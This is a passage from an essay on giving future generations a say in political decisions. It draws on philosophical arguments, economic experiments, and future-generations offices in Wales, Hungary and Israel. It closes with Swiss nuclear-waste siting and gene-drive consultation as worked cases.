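| Group | Welfare under the small plan | Welfare under the large plan | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 living islanders | 50 each | 47 each | 90,000 for small |
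| 10,000 people born only under the small plan | 90 each | Never exist | 900,000 for small |
| 1,000,000 people born only under the large plan | Never exist | 1 each | 1,000,000 for large |

The large plan wins by 10,000 votes, although every living islander votes against it and the lives it produces are barely worth living. Parfit used the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that such an outcome can be better if the population is large enough. Arrhenius says one could take the result as a refutation of this kind of democracy, or as a new, partly democratic reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

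Now suppose that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. People who exist under only one option then have nothing at stake, so their angels have no votes, and the small plan wins by 90,000 votes to none. Arrhenius expects that the living would usually rule the world on this assumption, because most future people exist under some options and not others. The consequences could be terrible. If one policy gave each living islander an extra unit of welfare and led to a million lives of constant pain, while another led to a million different people who flourished, the first policy would win by 30,000 votes to none, because neither million would have any votes.

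A critic could reject step 1 and give angels only to people who will actually exist. But which people will exist depends on the vote, so nobody could list them beforehand. Goodin found the same circularity when he asked whom a decision actually affects. Tännsjö points to a further difficulty with an example in which one policy would lead to ten billion very happy people, and another to eleven billion different people with lives barely worth living. Whichever policy wins, the people who exist as a result will approve of it, so their approval can't help anyone choose between the two.

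Step 2 is easier to attack, because it lets people who would otherwise never exist vote themselves into existence. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that the suffering in a possible life can require people not to create it, while the happiness in it only helps to make creating it permissible. An angel who followed this view would vote against her charge's suffering but could not vote for her charge's happiness. The large plan would lose its million votes, and the lives of constant pain would count heavily against the policy that led to them. But nearly every life contains some suffering, so angels who voted only on suffering would oppose almost every birth. Pummer's view avoids that result because happiness can help make creating a life permissible, but a weighted ballot cannot record a reason that permits without requiring.

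Arrhenius also leaves open whether every stake should give a person a vote. People might have a claim to a veto, or only to a part in the discussion, depending on how a decision affects them. He also thinks welfare may be the wrong measure of a stake, although any other measure that allows the same comparisons would lead to a similar result with a different total.

The most reasonable view seems to be that nobody has a claim to be brought into existence, but people who will exist have a claim not to live in misery. The board would then need a proxy for whoever will live on the island, but not for the people it could have created and didn't.

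### A thousand future people for each living one

Such a proxy still needs a definite amount of power. The island has 30,000 inhabitants, so a thousand later generations of the same size would contain 30 million people. If each had one proxy vote, the living would have about 0.1% of the total. Santos Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, warns that equal representation would give the unborn a supermajority and so risk over-inclusion. Weighting votes by stake wouldn't help if the typical future islander had as much to lose as a living one.

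Giving future people a single seat instead would leave them with almost no power. Suppose each ordinary member of the nine-member release board is 80% likely to approve the fly, independently of the others. Without a proxy, the chance of approval is 98%. If one seat goes to a proxy who always votes against, it falls only to 94%.

One way to limit the power of an unbounded population is to give each generation fewer votes the less likely it is to exist or to feel the effects of the decision. Suppose each generation counts for 90% as much as the one before. The votes of all later generations, relative to those of the living, then add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which never exceeds nine however many generations follow. If each generation counts for half as much, the sum never exceeds one. In general, if each generation's votes are multiplied by a factor *d* to get the next generation's,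 the limit is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

This solves the arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on the factor. At 90% the living have about a tenth of the votes, and at 50% they have half. Some dangers also grow with time. A waste container is more likely to have leaked after a thousand years than after ten, so later people may face a greater risk. Thompson accepts that nobody can predict in detail what distant generations will want, but he thinks we can be fairly confident they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Uncertainty about their preferences is therefore a poor reason to discount threats to their health.

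A fixed share of seats avoids guesses about how many people will be born. With three such proxies on the board instead of one, the chance of approval would fall to 66%. Thompson describes two proposals for legislatures. The political theorist Andrew Dobson would let members of groups committed to environmental sustainability elect special representatives. Kristian Ekeli, also a theorist, would give every citizen a second vote for candidates dedicated to future people. Thompson objects that Dobson's scheme gives some citizens two votes and others one, and that environmental groups don't represent all the interests of later generations. Ekeli's scheme keeps votes equal, but the government would have to decide which parties were really devoted to the future. Thompson also objects that any quota is arbitrary. A discount factor is arbitrary too, and the power that three seats confer is easier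 for everyone to see.

Proxies with permanent seats in a legislature would also vote on parking rules, which later people can change for themselves. A veto limited to serious and irreversible harm would give proxies power only where future people need it. Otten's master's thesis, *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, defends representatives outside the legislature who could veto laws that would badly harm future generations. Such a veto would cover the release, and its strength doesn't depend on how many people will be born.

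But someone, probably a court, would have to decide which harms count. Blocking the fly could also do lasting damage if the growers' insecticide is slowly ruining the island's groundwater. Ekeli's representatives could use a suspensive veto to delay a law but not defeat it. The delay would give the board time to compare the two dangers, although a determined majority could wait for it to end.

### Protecting later people's power to decide

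Thompson wants proxies to protect later citizens' control over their own decisions, which is a narrower task than promoting their welfare. In his view, the living should act as trustees of the democratic process. Under the less demanding version of his principle, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity to govern itself as it has. He compares this with John Locke's rule that someone who takes land for himself must leave "enough and as good" for others. Under the more demanding version, each generation must increase later people's control as far as it can without reducing its own.

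This approach avoids much of the non-identity problem, because trustees protect institutions for whoever will live under them. The trustees need to know little about what those people will want, and they don't cast a vote for each person. Thompson's model is the Roman Tribune of the Plebs, an official outside ordinary politics who could veto laws to protect a class that otherwise had no representation. His modern trustees could temporarily stop an action that would seriously damage future people's democratic capacities, and independent judges would review the challenge. They could also make governments publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any such damage.

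Trustees on the release board might have little to do, because wiping out the fly would leave the island's elections and courts as they were. One could object that later islanders would lose the power to decide whether to keep the fly, whereas refusing the release would leave them free to approve it. But if losing any option counts as damage to democracy, trustees could challenge almost every permanent change, from building a harbour to cutting down a wood. Thompson keeps their task narrow because he thinks wider predictions about later people's needs are too uncertain.

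His principle would protect Nora from a disaster that destroyed the institutions she needs to govern herself, but it would not clearly protect her from a poisoned well if the island's institutions were still sound. To protect her from both, the island would need a proxy whose power also covered irreversible physical harm.

### A proxy whom nobody can dismiss

All these arrangements appoint a living person to represent future people, who can neither choose nor remove her. Santos Campos argues that political representation normally involves both kinds of control. Without that control, the proxy in effect creates the group she claims to speak for and could attribute almost any wish to it. The laboratory's lawyer and the herb gatherers' spokesman could each claim that the islanders of the distant future agreed with him. Those islanders will also disagree among themselves. *Public Deliberation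 and the Inclusion of Future Generations* lists pluralism, along with non-identity, among the obstacles to representing them. If half wanted orchards and half wanted onions, a single proxy would have to ignore one half or say nothing useful about either.

One reply is that people don't always have to authorise a representative. Beckman defends this view in his 2025 paper, although he doubts that the living govern future people at all. Kavka and Warren point out that lawyers and trustees already act for unborn heirs, but Tännsjö doesn't find this a convincing model for political democracy. The comparison partly holds, since a child can't choose her guardian either. But a court can remove a bad guardian, and the child may be able to sue the guardian later, whereas Nora's proxy would have been dead for more than a century by the time Nora could complain.

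Some theorists would therefore judge a proxy by whether the people she spoke for later approve of what she did. Santos Campos mentions this as an alternative to authorisation beforehand. The non-identity problem makes this test unreliable, because people may approve of almost any policy without which they would not exist. A better test would use a standard that doesn't depend on whether they are glad to exist, such as whether the proxy did what she could to keep the wells safe.

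Thompson accepts that later people can't hold anyone to account in the ordinary way. He would hold trustees to the requirements of a clearly defined role and choose people with no further political ambitions. The living would still have to enforce those requirements. Island voters who could dismiss the proxy at will might do so as soon as she voted against cheaper fruit, but if nobody could dismiss her, she could use the office for her own causes. The island could give her one fixed term, make her publish her evidence, and let judges remove her for neglect or corruption but not for an unpopular vote.

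Santos Campos proposes to rely on children instead. They are alive, political decisions already apply to them, and representatives already have duties towards them. He argues that their long-term interests overlap with those of people not yet born. A baby born on the day of the board's vote may still be on the island in eighty years, drinking from the same well as people born decades after her. Children's interests can therefore help represent those of the next few generations. But waste that will leak in a thousand years threatens today's children no more than it threatens their parents, so children's interests can't represent those of the people who will live beside it.

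## Institutions and experiments that give future people a spokesperson

Even if there is a good argument for appointing a proxy for Nora, she would be one of nine people on the release board and might not change how the other eight decide. Economists have tested this kind of question in games where one group's choices determine how much money later groups can earn. Several countries have also set up public offices to speak for people not yet born, which provide some evidence of what governments do with such advice.

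### A resource that passes from group to group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A selfish player takes 20, because nobody in a later group can reward or punish her.

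In the first 20 games, each player decided alone, and 68% took no more than a fair share of ten units. Yet only four of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a pool, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. One player who took 20 units could be enough to destroy the pool, because even if the other four took 10 each, the group would use 60 units instead of 50.

In another 20 games, the players voted. Each of the five proposed an amount, and everyone received the median. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended, although nobody had been told to speak for the later groups.

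A simple calculation shows why the vote helped so much. Suppose fair players take exactly ten units and one greedy player always breaks the limit. If 68% of people are fair, five people deciding separately have a 15% chance of saving the pool, because all five must be fair. Under the median rule, three fair players are enough, which raises the chance to 81%. Voting also raised the proportion who proposed a fair share to 88%, which brings the chance to about 99%. Hauser and his co-authors think the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

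Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the comparison with 415 people recruited online and a limit of 40 units. Groups saved the pool 17% of the time without a vote and 88% with one. Other players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Their situation is closer to that of a board that doesn't know how much harm an island can absorb. Voting worked nearly as well for them, raising the figure from 23% to 85%.

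But the vote has to bind everyone. Hauser's team also ran games in which three players voted and the other two took as much as they liked. When the researchers simulated longer games from the players' choices, 1.5% of pools lasted for 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. Similarly, an island vote against the fly would do little for later islanders if a mainland laboratory could release it anyway.

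These results suggest that future people often suffer because the living don't trust one another. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tested this by comparing groups of three with people who decided alone. In the first generation, 98% of lone deciders left enough for the pool to refill, but only 70% of people in groups of three kept to a fair share. If mistrust is the main problem, the living may need a binding rule more than someone to remind them of the future.

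But a vote protects later groups only if most voters want to protect them, as most did in these games. Balmford and his co-authors mention another experiment, in which cooperation fell when players elected representatives to decide for them. A spokesperson might be more useful when most voters would rather take the money.

### One member who speaks for later groups

Future Design is a Japanese research programme, associated mainly with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, in which living people act as an "imaginary future generation". *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that tried this with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one they chose. The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next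 group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller one left them unchanged.

The analysis covered 180 students in twelve chains of five groups. In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This spokesperson received a share of whatever her own group took, so she gained no money by arguing for restraint. Groups with a spokesperson chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

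The spokespeople seem to have persuaded others as well as adding their own support. In their groups, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable sum, compared with 28% of students in groups without a spokesperson. Discussions also took longer, averaging nearly six minutes instead of three and a half.

A questionnaire measured how much each student cared about other people's earnings. In groups where all three members were generous, having a spokesperson made no significant difference. Among groups with at least one member who was not generous, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose the sustainable sum, compared with none of the nine without one. This is roughly the reverse of the voting games, where the voting rule worked by letting a considerate majority overrule the rest.

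The published results allow a closer look at how the effect changed along the chains.

| Place in the chain | Sustainable choices with a spokesperson | Sustainable choices without one |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Second group | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Third group | 4 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Fourth group | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Fifth group | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

The spokesperson's advantage disappeared in the fifth and last group of the chain, although nobody had told these students how long the chain would be. With so few groups, this could easily be chance, or the spokesperson's appeal may wear off once earlier groups have set a pattern. Each group could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent, and it is safer to treat each chain as one observation. Randomly reassigning the twelve chains to the two conditions produces an overall advantage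 for the spokesperson at least as large as the observed one about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real, but twelve chains are limited evidence on which to base an institution.

### An extra ballot for the future

A spokesperson could also vote on behalf of future people without being able to argue for them. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019) tested a similar rule on 321 students in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*. Two people voted on payments for themselves and a third person, who represented a later generation and had no vote. They could give everyone 500 yen, or take 600 each and leave the third person 300. Ties were broken at random.

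When these students had one ballot each, 37% voted for the equal split. The researchers then asked how they would vote if one of the two had a second ballot, with a recommendation to use it for the later generation. With two ballots, only 31% cast their own ballot for the equal split, but 73% cast the extra one for it. The other 27% did not follow the recommendation, which nobody enforced.

These figures imply that giving one person two of the three votes raises the equal split's chance of winning modestly, from 37% under ordinary voting to about 47%. That person gives both votes to the equal split just over 30% of the time, which decides the outcome. She divides them 43% of the time, leaving the decision to the other voter, who picks the equal split 38% of the time.

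Explaining the extra ballot also mattered. When the researchers gave no reason for it, only 30% of the single-ballot voters chose the equal split. Kamijo and his co-authors suggest that these voters thought the rule unfair and became more selfish. Members of the release board might react the same way if nobody explained to them why a colleague had a second vote.

### What the later groups leave out

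Kamijo and his co-authors warn that students in Japan may feel strong pressure to do what a professor seems to want, which would exaggerate the effect of appointing a spokesperson. Researchers have since tried related methods with people other than students. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021) describes a field version of the game with members of the public in Bangladesh, where rural groups made sustainable choices more often than urban ones. In Japan, Saijo's team has worked with local districts, asking some residents to speak as a future generation when planning with others who speak for the present.

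Studies of public discussion mostly record what people say. In *What Do People Say When They Become "Future People"?*, Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues invited participants to argue for the interests of later generations. In *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked consumers to consider rice policy from the perspective of people in 2050. Changed opinions in these discussions are encouraging, but a government could still ignore them.

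The games also make a spokesperson's job much easier than it would be on the island. The "future generation" in the Kochi experiment was sitting in the waiting room. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* (2023) used a later version with about seven days between groups, whereas Nora will be born two centuries after the release. The same students would make up the next group whatever the present group decided, so the non-identity problem never arose. Everyone also knew that the next group wanted more money.

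A proxy on the release board would have to work out what distant islanders will need, and whether losing the fly would matter to them, while the laboratory's experts disputed her evidence. Restraint would also cost the growers much of their income, whereas in Kochi it cost each student about 300 yen, and the online players could earn a bonus of at most one dollar. The experiments therefore provide some evidence on whether people can be moved to care, but very little on whether a proxy would know what to ask for.

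*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) is relevant to the proposal to let children's interests stand in for those of later generations. In the study, players given a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves cooperated more, except when the researchers also played them the sound of people chatting. Today's children have a similar stake in the coming decades, but not in the distant future.

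### The commissioner in Wales

The best-known office for future people is in Wales, where the 2015 Well-being of Future Generations Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) counts 55 public bodies under this duty. The commissioner can advise these bodies, encourage good practice and monitor their progress, but cannot veto or delay their decisions. The commissioner can also formally review a body, which must then follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting its objectives.

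A planned 14-mile motorway near Newport, known as the M4 relief road, seriously tested the office's influence. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued in *Commissioner challenges 1bn M4 road* that the scheme was unlikely to deliver well-being for future generations and that the £1.1 billion could be better spent. The Welsh Government had written the law she relied on, but it told the public inquiry that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*.

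In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, and the commissioner (2019) welcomed a "brave decision". Her influence on it is hard to judge, because Natural Resources Wales, the Gwent Wildlife Trust and the Association of British Ports had also objected, and Drakeford gave the cost as one of his reasons. The government had not accepted her reading of the Act. According to Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, Howe was still arranging a meeting with officials two weeks later to discuss fundamental differences over what it meant.

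The Act may have more effect when other people use it. Price writes in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that a Welsh seaweed farm relied on it to appeal successfully against a short-term licence. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, has no power to stop AI data centres from being built, but his office asked for a halt to them across Wales in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

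The First Minister appoints the commissioner, who publishes annual reports and audited accounts. Living people can therefore check how the office spends its money, but not whether it speaks accurately for anyone. The 2026 report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an invented ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks today's Wales for its bold choices and clean air. The device is harmless in a foreword, but it illustrates Santos Campos's worry that a proxy can attribute almost any wish to the people she represents, because the office invented the character who praises its work.

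### The Hungarian ombudsman

Hungary began with a stronger office. Its parliament created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2007, after a campaign by the non-profit group Védegylet and with the president's support. According to the research project CONVERGE, the first commissioner took office in 2008 with a staff of about 40. He could join court cases about environmental permits and seek the suspension of decisions that threatened serious damage. An early assessment, *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (2010), described his powers as "strong and very specific".

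They did not last long. In January 2012, a new law merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and the spokesperson for future generations became a deputy. Sándor Fülöp, the first ombudsman for future generations, resigned that year because of the change, as the office says in *The Role of the Ombudsman*.

The deputy can still comment on draft laws and plans. FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, notes that members of the public can petition the office and that a complaint may lead to review by the Constitutional Court. But the people addressed in the deputy's policy statements don't have to respond.

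In Hungary, the power to block a law on behalf of future people now lies with the Constitutional Court, as a dispute over groundwater shows. In 2018 parliament passed a bill that would have let people drill wells as deep as 80 metres without a permit. The president of the republic challenged the bill, and the court struck it down, citing the state's constitutional duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. Advice from the deputy ombudsman for future generations may also have helped.

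Parliament elects the deputy for six years by a two-thirds majority, which gives the deputy a broader mandate than a minister's appointee would have. Parliament also receives an annual report from the commissioner. In 2017, the environmental lawyer Gyula Bándi won the post by 178 votes to 5, Daily News Hungary reported. But a two-thirds rule offers little protection against a government that holds two-thirds of the seats, as Hungary's did when it merged the offices. The government elected in 2026 also has a two-thirds majority and has already begun to overhaul key institutions, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

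In 2001 Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations. The commissioner could demand time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which late in a legislative session could amount to a power to delay the bill. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

### The UN declaration

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which covers all generations that do not yet exist. They promised to use scientific evidence and forecasting to consider the long-term effects of their policies, and to coordinate this work across government. The declaration is not a treaty, so a state that breaks these promises faces no penalty. It gives future people no vote or veto and leaves each government to decide whether to appoint anyone to speak for them.

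The states agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. They also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. Price writes that the UN has proposed an envoy, while Business News Wales, in *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role*, says the UN has created one. Even an active envoy could only advise and persuade governments.

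### A seat inside or advice from outside

The laboratory spokespeople were full members of the group that made the decision, an advantage the Welsh and Hungarian offices lack. The other members had to answer them face to face before anyone could take the money. A commissioner usually comments from outside on a choice that ministers make among themselves, and ministers can dismiss the comment as unwarranted. The experiments are therefore better evidence for giving a proxy a seat on the release board than for appointing a commissioner to write to the board.

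The experiments also suggest that what a spokesperson says may matter more than her vote. In the experiment with the extra ballot, the two voters never talked, and the single-ballot voter was hardly more likely to choose the equal split than under ordinary voting (38% against 37%). In Kochi, where people argued, support among the other members was 26 percentage points higher. The games differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

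Suppose again that each ordinary member of the release board is 80% likely to approve the fly. A proxy who only votes against it lowers the chance of approval from 98% to 94%. If she also made each of the other eight members 26 percentage points less likely to approve, the chance would fall to about 45%. That is surely too optimistic, because she would have eight people to persuade instead of two, and Kamijo and his co-authors expect a spokesperson's effect to depend heavily on the ratio of spokespeople to other members. But even a third of that effect would do more than her vote alone, lowering the chance of approval to about 83%.

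With stronger powers, she would depend less on persuasion, but she might not keep them. The Hungarian ombudsman's independent office lasted less than four years and the Israeli commissioner's lasted five. The office of the Welsh commissioner, who can only advise and recommend, has lasted ten. Three cases don't prove that parliaments remove whoever obstructs them, and Hungary merged its other ombudsmen at the same time. Still, if the islanders' proxy could block popular projects, she would probably make enemies among the people who can abolish her post.

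Judging by the groundwater case, a power to sue might be easier to defend. The island could write a rule against irreversible harm into its constitution and let the proxy sue the board under it. Her seat would let her argue about every release, and judges would decide whether she could stop one.

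## Who was given a say over nuclear waste, gene drives and solar geoengineering

The release board is invented, but governments and researchers have faced the same questions in real projects. Switzerland has spent almost twenty years choosing a place to bury nuclear waste that will threaten one small area for many thousands of years. In Burkina Faso, scientists released altered mosquitoes as a step towards a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population the way the island's fly would. Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to prepare for an experiment on cooling the planet, which could one day affect nearly everyone. In each case, someone decided who was affected and what kind of say they would have, and someone else objected.

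### The Swiss search for a waste site

Swiss law requires the country to bury its radioactive waste deep underground, in principle within Switzerland. In 1993 Nagra, a cooperative founded by the nuclear plant operators and the federal government, chose a site at Wellenberg in the small canton of Nidwalden. The canton's voters had to approve the use of the ground beneath them, and in 1995 they refused. The operators then asked only to dig an exploratory tunnel, and the voters rejected that in 2002.

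The Swiss Federal Office of Energy runs the procedure that replaced this one. A footnote in its *Sectoral Plan for Deep Geological Repositories* (2008) records that cantonal licences are no longer necessary. A law that took effect in 2005 had abolished them, which ended Nidwalden's veto. The Federal Council, the national cabinet, now grants the licence, and parliament must approve it. Opponents can then force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

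The change solved a problem, because a canton with fewer than 40,000 inhabitants had twice blocked a facility that the whole country needed. But it left the people nearest the waste with little voting power. The region around the site Nagra now proposes had about 134,000 residents in 2010, some 108,000 of them in Switzerland. Those in Switzerland made up roughly 1.4% of the country's population, so even if they all voted against the repository, they would hardly affect the result of a national vote.

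Residents got regional conferences in place of the veto. These bring together delegates from municipalities, local organisations and the general population. Bühlmann (2014) reports in *Establishment of regional participation in the sectoral plan procedure* that more than 500 people were taking part in six possible siting regions by late 2013. Bühlmann lists 59 men and 10 women on the teams that set up the conferences, and two of the six teams had no women.

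Some municipalities were reluctant to accept the invitation. Cantonal law in Schaffhausen obliges the authorities to oppose any nuclear waste store, and municipalities there felt that the government was forcing them to cooperate. They eventually joined, reasoning that people who run away are always in the wrong. At Wellenberg, three municipalities left the preparatory team in 2010. Such reluctance is understandable, because although a seat in a conference that can't reject the repository may be worth having, taking it makes the procedure look more consensual than it is.

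### Who belonged to the region

A municipality belongs to a siting region automatically if the suitable rock lies beneath it or the surface buildings might stand on its land. Other municipalities can join only if they border one where the buildings might go and meet at least one condition in BFE's *Kriterien zur Definition der „weiteren betroffenen Gemeinden“* (2009). For example, construction or delivery traffic might have to pass through the municipality, or the buildings might be visible from it. Close economic ties with the municipalities above the rock also count.

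One of the economic tests for including a municipality measures commuting. Officials take the share of its workers who commute to the municipalities above the rock, add the share of its own jobs held by people from those places, and look for a total of about 50%. In the rule's worked examples, 20 of 100 workers commute out (20%) and people from the site fill 20 of 500 jobs (4%). A municipality with both figures would total 24%, well short of the threshold, though it could still be included if it shared a wine label or tourist board with the site.

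These conditions concern traffic, views and trade over the coming decades, not radiation escaping from the rock thousands of years from now, which is surely a large part of why people care where the waste goes. BFE deals with that danger through safety limits that apply inside and outside the region. A village can therefore get a seat because it sells wine under the same name as its neighbour, but the possibility that water might one day carry radioactive material towards it doesn't qualify it for one.

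The rule also conflicts with Goodin's view that adding unaffected people does no harm. BFE chose strict conditions because it reasoned that the more municipalities a region contained, the less weight the most directly affected ones would have. Strictness proved hard to maintain, and in the Südranden region officials added 37 municipalities to the five that lay above the suitable rock.

Seventeen years after writing the rule, the office was still discussing what it means to be affected. BFE's *Focus Tiefenlager* (2026) distinguishes the formal status that the procedure gives certain municipalities from people's own feeling of being affected. Some people who live far outside the region care a great deal, while others next to the site take hardly any interest. The newsletter also says that the decision affects people who are not yet born. Only the municipalities with formal status get seats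 by right.

### The German side of the border

Only Swiss municipalities can be included automatically, because the surface buildings must be in Switzerland. A German municipality can still join under the same conditions as a Swiss one that isn't included automatically, or because its authorities work regularly with those across the border. In Nördlich Lägern, the region that Nagra chose in 2022, six of the 49 municipalities and 19% of the residents were German when officials first drew the boundary.

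Germans in the conference have a fairly substantial chance to be heard. Members discuss where the surface buildings should go, propose projects for the region's development and comment on the results of each later stage. They don't decide whether Switzerland should build a repository, much as the people whom AI companies consulted could not decide whether to build a more powerful model. If there is a national referendum, only the Swiss members can vote in it.

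Lienhart, who was president of the Nördlich Lägern conference, recounts in *Zusammen Grenzen überwinden* (2021) that its German members then began to question whether to keep taking part. They pointed out that the waste was Switzerland's and disliked having the possible sites so near the border. Some Swiss members denied that Germans had any legitimate part in a Swiss procedure and sometimes saw them as obstructing it. In effect, the German members were appealing to the all-affected principle and these Swiss members to the all-subjected principle.

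The conference set up a working group with equal numbers from each country, held two moderated discussions and then took the matter to a full assembly. Lienhart reports that everyone agreed the effort had been worthwhile and that the two sides later reached an understanding on where the surface buildings should go. He attributes the quarrel more to interests and relationships than to disagreement over facts. Lienhart was not a neutral witness, but the German members did stay in the conference.

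However, residents on the German side were consistently more critical of both the project and the procedure in the latest survey of the region, according to Beirat Entsorgung's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a council that advises the Swiss government on waste disposal. watson's *Atomendlager* reported that the head of the neighbouring German district of Waldshut told a public meeting in September 2026 that Switzerland was imposing something on its neighbours, and that he wanted the border to play no part in deciding who gets compensation.

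The German municipality of Hohentengen is about two kilometres from the site. According to finanzen.at's *Schweizer Bericht* (2026), the project's environmental report rules out significant effects on neighbouring countries and predicts only a slight increase in construction traffic near the border. If that is right, an ordinary German resident risks little. A 35-year-old woman from the German border region told BFE that the threat's psychological effect often goes unmentioned, and that she worries about her children and the generations to come. Fear alone is a weak basis for a vote, since people can be afraid of almost anything, but she has a good claim to a hearing because she is exposed to whatever risk remains and had no part in creating it.

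Compensation, by contrast, doesn't depend on how dangerous the waste is. If a Swiss village deserves money for years of building work and a changed landscape, so does a German village with the same burden. In 2022 the German environment ministry called the repository a major burden but welcomed Switzerland's participatory way of choosing the site, Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to assess Swiss plan for nuclear repository near border* reported. In September 2026 one of the ministry's junior ministers said the Swiss government had promised compensation on both sides of the border.

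The negotiations have also produced the opposite complaint. Beirat Entsorgung describes tension between the municipalities closest to the site and the interests of the wider region, including its German members. The municipality of Stadel, where the main entrance will be, never wanted the repository and is now seeking the best terms it can get. Its officials find it hard to represent both Stadel and the region. If the total sum is fixed, including more municipalities leaves less money for those next to the building sites, so over-inclusion can harm them even when there is no vote.

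The municipalities also gain less from being included in the negotiations than the power companies do, because part-time politicians on village councils are bargaining with experienced companies. The plant operators, who will pay, complained repeatedly that BFE was exceeding its powers by helping the municipalities prepare. BFE then limited itself to observing and left legal support to the cantons.

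### Protection for people who will live above the waste

Later generations have no representative in the conferences. Switzerland protects them mainly by limiting what people may do today. Under the safety principles in SFOE's plan, the repository may never expose anyone, in any country, to more risk than Swiss rules allow today. For events that experts expect, the limit is a yearly dose of 0.1 millisieverts, a few per cent of natural background radiation. For unlikely events, each person's added risk of death must stay below one in a million per year.

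On paper, a German child born in twelve thousand years has the same protection as a voter in Zurich. The rule only places a duty on the deciders, which is the weakest kind of say, but it may do more for that child than a proxy with one seat among nine. That protection still depends on geologists' predictions being right. The limit also applies to each person separately, so it doesn't cap total deaths across an unbounded population. If a community of 1,000 people lived exactly at the limit for 100,000 years, the waste would kill about 100 people without anyone breaking the rule.

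The plan also leaves some control to the next few generations. Part of the repository will be a pilot facility for monitoring. The law requires a long observation period after the last waste goes in, during which operators can still retrieve the waste without great effort. The current schedule has the first waste arriving in 2050 and the final sealing in 2125. One member of the Nördlich Lägern conference was 18 when BFE interviewed her in 2026. If the schedule holds, she will be 42 when the first waste arrives and would be 117 at the sealing, so the people who decide whether to close the repository will mostly be her grandchildren's age or younger.

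After that, later generations give up control in exchange for safety. Retrieving the waste would become much harder, but nobody would have to guard or maintain the repository, and the rules forbid a design that needs such care. That order seems right. Thompson wanted the living to preserve later people's power to decide. An open repository does this, but it also requires those later people to remain a stable society with engineers and money. Swiss law adds a permanent marker above the site, which will help only if people can still read it and believe it.

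The project has taken much longer than planned. In 2008 its planners expected site selection to take about ten years, with one repository ready by 2030 and another by 2040. Nagra's *What is the procedure for identifying the most suitable repository site?* dates the licence application for Nördlich Lägern to November 2024. According to BFE's August 2026 newsletter, the Federal Council will decide in 2029, but a few weeks later the energy minister, Albert Rösti, spoke of 2030, with a popular vote in about 2033. The less dangerous waste is now expected to go underground from 2050 and the most dangerous from 2060, both twenty years later than planned. Drilling and safety reviews account for some of the time, so nobody can say how much of the delay the conferences caused.

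The repository that people vote on may also differ from the one they discussed. Nagra is considering no longer separating the storage areas for the two kinds of waste. It says this would reduce some redundancy without making the repository less safe. The advisory council has criticised the idea because the two kinds might interact. It also worries about how the public will react to changes in a project that the Federal Council has not yet approved.

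### A village's agreement to a mosquito release

A gene drive is meant to spread, so it is much harder to say who lives near one than who lives near a waste repository, which stays in place. The main attempt to classify the people concerned is *Engaging Communities, Stakeholders, and Publics* (2016), a chapter of a report by the National Academies, the leading scientific advisory body in the United States. It defines communities as groups who live near enough to a possible release site to have "a tangible and immediate interest in the project". Stakeholders have a direct professional or personal interest, wherever they live. Publics are the wider groups who take part in a society's decisions but have no direct connection to gene drives.

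On the island, the herb gatherers would be part of the community, and a mainland clerk would belong to a public. The seed farmer thirty kilometres across the strait would probably count as a stakeholder, although she could lose as much as any gatherer. The chapter also mentions a definition under which a community includes at least everyone who shares the identified risks of the research. That would put her in the same group as the gatherers. The National Academies preferred to stress geography, which is easier to apply in a trial but stops being useful once the organism starts to spread.

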